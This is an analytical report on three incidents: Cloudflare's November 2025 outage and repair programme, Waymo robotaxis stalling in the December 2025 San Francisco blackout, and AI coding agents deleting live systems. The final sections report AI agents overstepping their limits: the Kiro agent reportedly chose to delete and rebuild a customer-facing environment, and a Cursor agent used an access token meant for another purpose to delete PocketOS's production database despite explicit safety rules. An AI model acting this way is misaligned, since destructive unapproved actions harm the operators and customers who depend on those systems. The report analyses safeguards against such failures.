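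The size check in the new version of the proxy detected the malformed file and produced an error. But the code then called a function named "unwrap", which assumes that the previous operation succeeded and halts the program if it did not. The proxy stopped processing the request, and the visitor received an error page. Cloudflare had no fallback for a file that failed the check, so the module failed closed, although no one had chosen that behavior.

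### Why the fault came and went

Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually across the database cluster. Every five minutes, the query ran on some part of the cluster. It produced a bad file if that part already had the new permissions and a good one otherwise, and the file then went to the whole network. According to ThousandEyes, the same test of a service could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

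Rolling out the new database permissions gradually gave the network almost no protection, because any bad file would reach every machine, however small the updated part of the cluster was. If a third of the cluster had the new permissions and each query landed on a part at random, the chance of at least one bad file in half an hour, or six runs, would be 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91%. Once the change had reached the entire cluster, every file was bad and the recoveries stopped.

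The engineers suspected an attack because internal errors rarely go away on their own and then return. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices that floods its targets with traffic. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down at the same time, and some of the team took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's own systems.

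An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and an engineer began to investigate a minute later. The most visible symptom was a high error rate in one of Cloudflare's storage services, so the team tried to restore that service by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had put an earlier file in place everywhere and most traffic was flowing again. Nearly the whole three hours went on diagnosis and on preparing a fix that consisted of an old file and a restart. (Cloudflare's accounts differ on the length. Prince's text has the failures starting at 11:20 and his timeline at 11:28, while the company's later repair plan, from Cloudflare (2025), gives a total of about two hours and ten minutes.)

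### A visible crash and a silent zero

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the core proxy to a new one, and the bad file reached both. Visitors to sites on the new proxy saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but could not calculate bot scores properly, so it gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as likely bot traffic. Sites that blocked low scores turned away large numbers of real people, while sites that had no rules based on the score were unaffected.

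For most site owners the crash was worse. A newspaper that only recorded the scores could lose all its readers on the new proxy but none on the old one. At 13:05, Cloudflare's engineers moved two of the company's own services back to an earlier version of the proxy because the fault, though still present, did less damage there.

A site with strict blocking rules lost its visitors whether the proxy crashed or returned zeros, but the zeros were probably worse for its owner. A zero looks like an ordinary score, so the owner's records would have shown a firewall successfully blocking a flood of bots, while an error page would have shown that something had broken. The crashes also helped the engineers, because error counts rose at once and an automated test detected the errors. If every customer had still been on the old proxy, fewer sites would have gone down, but the fault could easily have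 lasted longer.

A better design would have returned an explicit "no score" and let each customer decide beforehand how to handle it. A ticket seller in the middle of a sale might prefer to block visitors without a score, while a hospital might prefer to let everyone reach its appointment page. After its next outage, Cloudflare (2025) wrote that some services would probably offer customers this choice.

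### Storage, login and the dashboard

Workers KV, which stores small pieces of data for customers' programs and for Cloudflare's own, was the first service affected. Requests to it pass through the core proxy, so it began returning errors, which spread to the services that read from it. One of these was Access, which checks the identity of a company's staff before they can open its internal applications. Most new logins through Access failed from the start of the incident until 13:05. Nobody reached an application without a check, and people who had already logged in could keep working.

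The dashboard, where customers change their Cloudflare settings, depended on Workers KV and on Turnstile, the login page's test for bots. Turnstile failed to load, and from 11:30 to 13:10 most customers who were not already logged in could not reach the settings that might have helped them. The dashboard became hard to reach again from 14:40 to 15:30, after the repair, because a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded it. Cloudflare restored the last affected services at 17:06.

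The error-reporting tools also slowed down the responses that still worked. They attach debugging information to each unhandled error, and doing this for so many errors took a lot of processing power. The email security service lost one source of information about senders and detected spam less accurately, but Cloudflare found no critical harm to customers.

Some customers worked around the outage by changing their address records so that visitors connected directly to the site's servers. This restored their sites but removed Cloudflare's bot filtering and its copies of pages stored near visitors. ThousandEyes saw the first of these changes at about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. X switched at about 13:40. Its network delay rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds when measured from Tokyo, and from 4.1 to 8.3 milliseconds from Seattle. The added delay was minor compared with being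 offline, but a site that was also under attack would have lost Cloudflare's protection.

### Code Orange

On 19 December 2025, Cloudflare announced a repair programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all other work. It finished the programme in April 2026.

Its largest part changed how configuration reaches the network. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its employees' traffic and then to growing shares of its customers, and automatically reversed a release if something looked wrong. Configuration went out through a separate system, which delivers a change to 90% of servers within seconds. The company had treated the feature file as configuration, although a bad file can stop a program just as bad code can. A new tool called Snapstone now packages configuration changes, releases them gradually, monitors the results and reverses bad releases.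 It can handle both simple settings and data files such as the feature file.

If Cloudflare releases the feature file in stages, the last customers to receive it run on older bot detection for a while, and Cloudflare updates the file so often because new attacks keep appearing. The company concluded that near-instant release is rarely necessary. That seems right for this file, since a delay of some minutes slightly weakens one filter, while a bad file can take down the network.

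The programme also reviewed what each critical module does when something it depends on fails. Cloudflare identified two places where the November error could have been contained with little or no harm to customers. The code that read the oversized file should have fallen back on validated default values, even though this meant losing some recent fine-tuning. When Bot Management failed, the core proxy should have let the traffic through with a rough classification instead of dropping it. Under the new design, the module rejects a file it cannot read and keeps the previous one. If it has no previous file, it fails open.

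Access, by contrast, should fail closed, because failing open would let strangers into a company's internal applications. Failing open is also risky for bot filtering, because anyone who could crash the module could get past the filter.

Keeping the last good file can also hide a fault. If every machine rejects the new file and keeps using the old one, visitors see no errors and the release looks healthy, but the bot detection becomes increasingly outdated. Cloudflare planned for its systems to log such rejections. The log entries also have to trigger an alarm so that engineers notice the fault before detection gradually gets worse.

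Cloudflare also wrote its engineering lessons into mandatory rules. One bans "unwrap" outside tests and build scripts, and another requires each service to check that whatever it depends on is in an expected state. AI agents review all code against the rules and send suspected violations to a person. According to Cloudflare, the rules would have stopped both the November and the December errors before release. This is easy to believe for "unwrap", because a simple text search can find the word. But deciding whether a program has checked its inputs adequately requires judgement, and Cloudflare gives no figures for how often the AI reviewers miss a violation.

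During both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept engineers from tools they needed. So in the last part of the programme, the company created backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026.

### What later outages add

Cloudflare had two more serious outages before the programme was complete.

| | 18 November 2025 | 5 December 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
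|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Database permissions | Switching off an internal test tool | Automatic removal of customers' address blocks |
| Spread | Whole network, with each bad file | Whole network, within seconds | One address block after another |
| Extent | Most core traffic | 28% of web traffic | 25% of the address blocks that customers bring themselves |
| Time until engineers stopped it | About 3 hours | 25 minutes | 50 minutes, with full repair after 5 hours |

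In December, engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a newly found weakness in React, a widely used web framework. They released the main change gradually, but an internal test tool could not handle it, so they switched the tool off through the same kind of instant, global channel that had spread the bad file in November. The off switch had never been used on that type of rule, and the old proxy crashed when it looked for the result of a rule it had just skipped. The new proxy handled the same situation without an error, the reverse of what happened in November, so neither version was safer in both outages. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), by a reliability engineer, defends such switches as useful in a crisis, and Cloudflare had used this one successfully before. However, an emergency switch needs to be tested on every type of component or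 rule it can disable.

Cloudflare believed that its planned repairs would have helped in December, but it had not finished them. In February the repair work caused the outage. Engineers were automating the removal of blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted to use through Cloudflare, a risky task that had been done manually. The new program was supposed to request only the blocks marked for deletion, but it left the value of the deletion setting empty, so the server returned every block and the program began to delete them all, as Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the incident. This is a reason to roll out safeguards in stages too, but not to keep the manual task, which was also dangerous.

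The program deleted the blocks slowly, which limited the damage. It had removed about 1,100 of 4,306 when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, and at that rate it would have removed the rest within another two and a half hours. A gradual change reduces harm only if a person or program notices the harm and stops the change in time. Tuber and Trumic promise an automatic cut-off for unusually fast or broad deletions. The system for restoring an earlier state was not yet in use that day, which is partly why the full repair took so long.

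Cloudflare's record since April 2026 is encouraging but short. By late October, the company had published no account of a new global outage of its own, and Financial Express' mid-November review, *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), lists only the February incident for Cloudflare. Smaller faults still occur. Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday* reports that some customers had trouble with the dashboard for about half an hour on 26 November, while websites and their protection kept working.

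Seven quiet months cannot show that the repairs work. Prince described November's outage as the worst since 2019 and the only one in more than six years to stop most core traffic. If such outages occurred at random about once in six years, seven months would pass without one about nine times in ten, even if Cloudflare had repaired nothing. The three incidents between November and February suggest a higher rate, which would make the quiet months stronger evidence that the repairs work, but three are too few to estimate the rate. A defect can also lie dormant through a quiet period. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the defect behind Microsoft's outage of November 2026 dated from an update in July and appeared only when the load rose.

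## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars there. Many of them stopped at dark intersections to wait for staff to confirm that they could go, and the staff could not keep up with the requests. The cars stayed still when they should have moved, the opposite of the Cruise taxi's error, and some of them were in front of fire engines.

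Waymo published its account three days later. The city's account comes mainly from a public hearing on 2 March 2026, which the county's transportation authority (SFCTA) summarized and a local outlet, The Voice of San Francisco, reported in detail. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, adds some figures from a *Fast Company* investigation of public records in three cities.

### Remote assistance at a dark signal

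Drivers are supposed to treat an intersection with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then goes in turn. Waymo designed its cars to do the same. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, however, the software sometimes also requests a "confirmation check" from a remote assistant, an employee who answers the software's queries about difficult situations.

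This caution is justified because a working signal can look dark when a truck hides it or low sun washes out the lamps. A car that then treats a red light as a four-way stop may pull out in front of crossing traffic. Waymo introduced the checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller outages.

According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests to its assistants. The backlog delayed answers and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Even a correct answer could arrive after a car had blocked an intersection for many minutes. Chinmay Jain, who directs product work on Waymo's driving behaviour, told the hearing that the cars had coped early in the blackout but had more trouble as it continued into the evening.

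### What the city recorded

Waymo's own data, which it submitted to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), list 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. GSMinfo specifies that these were stops of two minutes or more. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., which works out at about two stops per car. (SFCTA's summary has more than 1,500 robotaxis stalling, apparently because it counts each stop as a separate car.)

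These figures are consistent with Waymo's 7,000 crossings. Together they work out to about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some stops may have happened elsewhere in traffic.

People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo. The SFCTA summary confirms only that first responders removed at least two of the cars, so Waymo's crews or tow trucks probably retrieved most of them. More seriously, at least three cars hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, concedes that the city's records do not fully show how the cars affected emergency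 response, so there may have been other cases.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. According to GSMinfo, they spent nearly three hours on the line in total, on a day when 911 calls rose by 40%. One employee's call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had slowed the hotline. The surge had therefore disrupted both the help the cars relied on and the line the city used to report blocked fire engines.

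The mayor, Daniel Lurie, reached Waymo by texting its co-chief executive. His first message, at 5:46 p.m., was about a car blocking a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 4 p.m. the company had said it was still serving the city. It paused service at 6 p.m., but Lurie seems to have learned this only at 8:24. Waymo said at the hearing that it had waited to pause service because it wanted passengers to finish their trips and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

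Waymo caused only part of the gridlock, and pictures from that night exaggerate its share. The dark signals also jammed ordinary traffic, and the city's rail services had to cut back, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes. Gizmodo points out that some of the robotaxis people filmed were parked safely at the roadside on Waymo's instructions until the company called them back to its depots in groups.

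### An invented queue

An example with invented numbers shows how a surge affects a help desk. Suppose 100 assistants are on duty and each request takes one minute, so they can answer 100 requests a minute. On a normal day, 60 requests arrive each minute and about 60 assistants are busy at any moment. The other 40 are free, so a car gets its answer with almost no delay.

In a blackout, 150 requests arrive each minute. The assistants still answer 100, and the backlog grows by 50 a minute.

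| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 1,500 | 15 minutes |
| 60 | 3,000 | 30 minutes |

Requests have risen by a factor of two and a half, but the wait has gone from almost nothing to half an hour. The delays also continue after the surge ends. If requests fall back to 60 a minute after the first hour, the assistants reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute and need another 75 minutes to clear it.

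Answering the most urgent requests first would help some cars a great deal. Suppose three of the 150 requests each minute come from cars blocking an emergency vehicle. If these go to the front of the queue, they get an answer almost at once instead of after half an hour, while the backlog of other requests grows as before. This requires someone to identify the urgent requests, and in San Francisco the dispatchers who knew which cars were blocking emergency vehicles were on hold.

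The real queue could hardly have reached 3,000 requests, because there were only 800 cars and a stopped car waits for its answer before it needs another. The hearing also established that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all 800 cars had asked for help at the same moment, 70 assistants would have finished in under 12 minutes at one minute per request, or in about 34 minutes at three minutes per request. Some assistants were presumably also helping cars in other cities. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is closer.

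A shortage of staff may not have been the only problem. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specializes in automated driving, suspected in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry is bad at sorting and assigning requests once they exceed the staff's capacity, which can cause longer delays than the shortage alone would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant clears the second car in a line, that car still can't move until the first one does, so a system that treats every car separately wastes answers on cars that are still blocked. Waymo later told the hearing that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems, which is consistent with Smith's suspicion but does not prove it.

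Smith also speculated that the power cut might have disabled the mobile networks, or that the cars might have rejected every action the assistants proposed. Waymo's account points to overload instead. A longer outage or an earthquake could still cut the connection, and then even a very large staff couldn't help.

### Why one blackout overwhelms the staff

Companies can run many cars with few assistants because the cars seldom need help at the same time. In the invented queue, suppose that each of 1,000 cars has a 6% chance of needing help in any given minute, independently of the others. The number needing help would average 60 and usually stay within about 15 of that. It would exceed 100 less than once in a million minutes, and a year has only about 526,000 minutes. A manager who studied a year of records would reasonably conclude that 100 assistants were enough.

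In a blackout, the cars' requests for help are no longer independent. Every car meets dark signals, which might raise the chance of needing help from 6% to 15% for all of them at the same time. The average would then be 150 requests a minute until the power comes back. This problem did not show up during the quiet year, when one car's difficulty had nothing to do with another's. It is a common-cause failure, and its cause, the blackout, lies outside the software.

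Eight hundred human taxi drivers would also have met the dark signals at the same time, but each would have decided what to do without asking anyone. Some would have hesitated or driven badly, but that would not have made the others wait longer for an answer.

The confirmation rule made the problem worse because it applied regardless of how busy the assistants were. If software requests help whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, the number of requests depends entirely on conditions in the street, and it peaks when the staff have the least time for each one. The assistants were also repeatedly giving much the same answer. One person could have confirmed that the power was out in a district for every car in it.

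A mistake in a shared outage notice would reach the whole fleet. Waymo could limit the damage by having cars use the notice only to resolve doubt about signals that already look dark. A car that saw a lit red light would then stop for it regardless of the notice.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if the company had let them proceed without human confirmation. The 7,000 crossings give his view some support, but Waymo's account doesn't show how many of them a person approved or how often an assistant told a car to wait. If assistants almost never did so, the check caused delay for little benefit, but if they did so once in 50 requests, dropping the check on a night with thousands of crossings could have caused several crashes.

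Where a robotaxi waits also matters, because one stopped in a traffic lane delays everyone behind it, including ambulances, while one at the kerb delays only its passenger. Smith wants the industry's standard for automated driving to set a minimum for what counts as a safe state when a car cannot continue driving. He would arguably not class a system at level 4, the grade for cars that need no human backup within their operating area, if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Such a rule would have protected the public despite the long queue, though a car cannot always reach the kerb in heavy traffic.

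### Testing the repairs against later stoppages

Waymo's main fix was a fleet-wide software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. By the March hearing it had added training for hotline staff and was considering whether workers from companies such as DoorDash could help with stalled cars. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

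The update addresses the right part of the problem because it reduces the number of requests for assistance, whereas extra assistants would only let Waymo handle more of them. Neither of the two large stoppages that followed in San Francisco began with a power cut, so they tested Waymo's wider promise to handle emergencies better but not the update itself.

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the traffic afterwards in and around the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of battery. Tow trucks could not get through the jam, and removing some of the cars took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Shuttle buses were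 stuck in the same traffic.

In a scene closely matching what Smith had seen in December, a disabled Waymo at one intersection left a line of other robotaxis stopped behind it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers gradually realized that the cars were not going to move and overtook them one by one. Waiting for the car in front may have been sensible for each robotaxi, but together they blocked a lane.

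Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, in a statement quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, unplanned road closures. It said its roadside team had worked quickly to clear the cars. Barmann (2026) points out in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that larger crowds than the city expected, many of them in their own cars, also contributed. In a letter he describes, Uber blames Waymo for several key obstructions, but Uber competes with Waymo for passengers. Even if Waymo's account is right, a fleet that needed hours to clear its own stalled cars was not ready for a large emergency.

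The next stoppage came with a storm on 18 November 2026. At least five Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to the mayor. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that staff tried for half an hour to free one passenger's car from a flooded intersection before they managed to move it remotely into the right-hand lane. It probably took that long because the staff could not find a safe manoeuvre for the car in standing water. They are unlikely to have been overloaded, since so few cars were stuck.

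Waymo had been working on floods since the spring. In April an empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and a creek swept it away. The company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles and said it would restrict their access to areas where flash floods could occur, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) suggests from the November trouble that the problem may be more complicated than it looks. In San Francisco, some cars blocked the road because they would not cross the water. This is much better for passengers than driving into a creek, but, as at the dark signals, the car's caution obstructs other road users.

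Waymo's clearest improvement is that it now suspends service earlier. In December 2025 it kept taking passengers for hours after the traffic signals failed. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the company reduced its fleet before a storm and suspended service at about 11 a.m., and that the following week it suspended service before the next storm arrived. A pause works regardless of which conditions the cars would have mishandled, because it takes them off the road. But pausing in advance depends on a forecast, and nobody can forecast an earthquake or a substation fire.

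### Calls for regulation and the safety record

Within days of the blackout, Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now require some proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's robotics centre and used to advise the federal road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote assistance, including a requirement for backup staff to deal with catastrophic failures. Both experts would require companies to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

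The queue supports their point about size. If a fleet doubles and the staff does not, twice as many cars will need help from the same number of people in the next blackout. Tests of a single car cannot reveal this problem, because each car drives as well as before.

Waymo answers its critics largely by citing its crash record. At the March hearing, it claimed that its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers would have had. It has since estimated that at least 841 people avoided injuries over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Both figures come from Waymo's own analyses. Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) objects that traffic injuries in San Francisco did not fall as Waymo expanded, going from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. This is weak evidence against Waymo's claim, because a fleet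 that drives a small share of the city's miles could be much safer than human drivers without visibly changing the total.

A better objection is that crash figures leave out the harm from delayed emergency responses, such as a patient waiting 40 minutes for an ambulance. If Waymo's estimate is even roughly right, the cars' benefit on ordinary days probably outweighs the three obstructed emergency responses that the city documented in December. But an earthquake could reverse that balance in one afternoon, because the same cars could block many more ambulances. Koopman's demand for proof is therefore reasonable even if one accepts all of Waymo's safety figures.

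The city had little power to act because the state regulates robotaxis. San Francisco's transport and fire officials had reported dozens of stalled robotaxis before the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved the service (Fortune, 2025). After the blackout, the CPUC concentrated on getting information. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative at a January 2026 conference would not give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. An administrative law judge then told companies that wanted to keep answers confidential to justify this in detail and to file redacted versions for the public (CPUC, 2026). The count of 1,593 stoppages was public by the March hearing.

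A recently passed state law will let first responders declare emergency areas that robotaxis must avoid. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, compared the law's 30-second requirement with the roughly 50 minutes a city employee had spent on the hotline. From 2028, California will also fine robotaxi companies whose cars obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026).

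Federal action began on 8 July 2026, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to the main developers about driverless cars that had entered emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and called the companies to meetings by the end of the month. Maxwell (2026) reports in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* that Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the Bay Area, introduced a bill later in July to set standard procedures for driverless cars that meet emergency crews.

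That same month, Lurie, who had championed Waymo's expansion, asked the state for something close to Koopman's proof. According to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026), he wanted companies to show, before deploying at scale, that they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with the city and withstand surges in traffic. Waymo replied that it appreciated his input and that its cars had successfully served some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup matches.

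The toughest measure so far concerns a different problem: on 17 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Three of its cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade, according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and it took its cars off freeways in every state.

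## The Amazon cloud interruption of December 2025 and the AI agent Kiro

Waymo's cars got stuck in the San Francisco blackout because they asked people for confirmation more often than the people could answer. By contrast, the Financial Times reported that in the same month engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let an AI coding tool called Kiro change a live system without a second person's approval. Kiro deleted an environment and rebuilt it, and a service for customers was interrupted for 13 hours. The harm was small because the service was a tool for tracking cloud bills. Amazon and its critics still disagree about the cause.

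### From a score to a command

A coding agent such as Kiro chooses the action itself, whereas Cloudflare's bot model only returns a score. A surrounding program sends a language model the task, runs the command the model returns, and sends back the result, repeating this until the model reports that the task is done. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that an agent can search files, write code, use login keys and call outside services. A wrong command can therefore do damage before anyone reads it.

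The system that receives the command checks only whether the sender has permission. On AWS, permissions usually come from a role, a named set of rights that a person or program takes on. If the role includes the right to delete a database, AWS carries out a valid deletion request whether it came from an engineer, a script or an agent. A mistaken deletion is a plausible wrong output, and it passes the permission check whenever the role allows it.

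Agents can also lose track of the system they are changing. A June report in Fortune (2026) on AWS's research describes agents that reason for too long without checking the real environment. Their assumptions about its state become less accurate, and they issue commands based on those assumptions.

### What happened in mid-December

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They said the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the servers, databases and settings on which a program runs.

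Rebuilding a system from scratch can be a sound way to clear a fault because it replaces a muddled configuration with a clean one. But users lose the service until the rebuild is finished, unless a second copy is running. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, says the operation tore down and replaced the system through CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds systems from written templates. Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs, does not say how he knows this. Amazon has called the interruption brief, but its public statement does not say how long the interruption lasted or why the rebuild took so long.

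The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to view and analyse their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. A region is a group of data centres in one area. In a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon said that it has 39 regions worldwide, that computing, storage, databases and AI services kept working, and that no customer had enquired about the problem.

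Quinn objects that "one of 39 regions" makes the event sound smaller than it was, because Cost Explorer went down for the whole of AWS's mainland China partition, which AWS runs separately from the rest of its cloud. Both descriptions could be true if one region serves the whole partition. Either way, customers could not see their spending for half a day, but their own websites and programs kept running. Jacobs notes in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that an AWS outage two months earlier lasted 15 hours and disrupted ChatGPT and other applications.

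Employees also told the Financial Times about an earlier interruption involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. The December event is therefore the only AWS interruption in the newspaper's report that Amazon acknowledges.

### User error or AI error

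Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". The engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and by default Kiro asks for authorization before it acts. The company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action.

This explains why the deletion succeeded but not why Kiro tried it. In the terminology of Avižienis and colleagues, the broad role was a dormant fault that Kiro's command activated, and the interruption required both. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but AI's involvement was a coincidence only if an engineer would have been about as likely to choose that repair.

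The critics doubt this. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says the core problem is that agents predict without understanding. Before deleting a live system, an engineer would normally ask who is using it and how long the rebuild will take. Amazon's review of the incident is internal, so outsiders cannot tell whether Kiro had this information and misjudged it, or never looked for it.

*Entirely Foreseeable AWS Outages* (rysiek, 2026) raises a second criticism, about testing. It compares Kiro with older automation tools such as Ansible and Puppet, which generally do the same thing each time they run the same script. Engineers can test the script and then rely on it, but an agent may respond to the same instruction with different commands, so a successful trial is weaker evidence about the next run. However, predictable programs also delete things they should not, as Cloudflare's address-removal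 program did in February 2026.

Amazon places most of the responsibility on one engineer. According to the Financial Times' sources, however, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers did not need the second approval that such changes normally require. Individual engineers do not usually make those decisions, so even if "user error" is accurate, the people who set up the roles and exceptions share the responsibility. Quinn accuses Amazon of blaming its engineers to protect AI's reputation, although he does not think that AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous or that Amazon's outages are unusual. Amazon also sells agents like Kiro, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer its own explanation.

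The two sides are closest on prevention. After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, and added staff training. These measures are compatible with Amazon's explanation of user error, since peer review also guards against human mistakes, though The Decoder finds the two hard to reconcile. The measures do suggest that one person's misjudgement could previously take down a service.

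### Safeguards against a mistaken deletion

Least privilege, a second person's approval and deletion protection could each have stopped the reported sequence before anything was lost. Other common safeguards would mainly have revealed the agent's plan or shortened the interruption.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the rights that its task needs. An agent should have only those of the engineer's rights that the task requires, which are usually far fewer than the engineer holds. If an engineer who can read, edit and delete in 40 systems asks an agent to correct a setting in one of them, the agent needs only to read and edit that one system. If Kiro had worked under a role without the right to delete, AWS would have refused the command, regardless of the model's confidence. Amazon's own diagnosis implies this. However, engineers repairing a fault often don't know in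 advance which rights they will need, so they are tempted to grant too many.

Restricting an agent's own role is not enough if it can find other credentials. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a login problem. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it then used an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad rights at Railway, the company's cloud host. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. Techzine concludes that such rules are not enforceable controls and that the limits must be in the infrastructure. The case supports this, because a token without deletion rights cannot be used to delete a database, even by a model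 that disregards its instructions.

A second person's approval would probably have prevented the December deletion, because a colleague who saw a request to delete a live environment would have had good reason to ask why. Kiro's default request for authorization is a weaker safeguard because it goes to the engineer already using the tool. According to a column reposted on longform.social, an AWS spokesperson said the user error was the engineer's misunderstanding, not the approved request. If that is accurate, asking the same engineer again would not have helped.

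Peer review also depends on who reviews and how much they have to read. The Stack noted that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer. Quinn adds that the reviews need the same staff Amazon has been laying off, about 30,000 of them in October 2025 and January 2026. As agents propose more changes, reviewers could face a backlog like the one at Waymo's help desk, or start approving requests without reading them. A company could require human approval only for commands that delete or replace something in production, which should be a small share of the total.

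Deletion protection is a setting that makes a system reject any attempt to delete a database or server until someone switches the setting off. It would have blocked Kiro's first step only if Kiro's role could not change the setting. With the engineer's full rights, the agent could have switched the protection off and tried again. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane complained that Railway had not even required anyone to type "DELETE" to confirm. Typing a confirmation slows down a careless person, but an agent can do it as easily as it issues the original command.

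A dry run lists what a command would do without carrying it out. CloudFormation can show which parts of a system a proposed update would remove or replace. Such a list would have shown an engineer who misunderstood the plan what it would do, if the engineer had read it. If only the agent reads the list, it may see no problem, because it intended the deletion. A fixed rule is more dependable, such as one that blocks any plan to delete a live database until a person approves it.

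Making the change reversible could have saved most of the 13 hours, though it would not have prevented Kiro's choice. Engineers can build the new environment beside the old one, move users across, and delete the old one only after several days without trouble. If the new environment fails, they move the users back. This limits the damage even when everyone has approved a bad plan. Backups protect data in a similar way if they are stored separately. PocketOS kept its backups on the same storage volume as the database, so the agent deleted both with one command in nine seconds. Crane said the latest backup he could recover was three months old.

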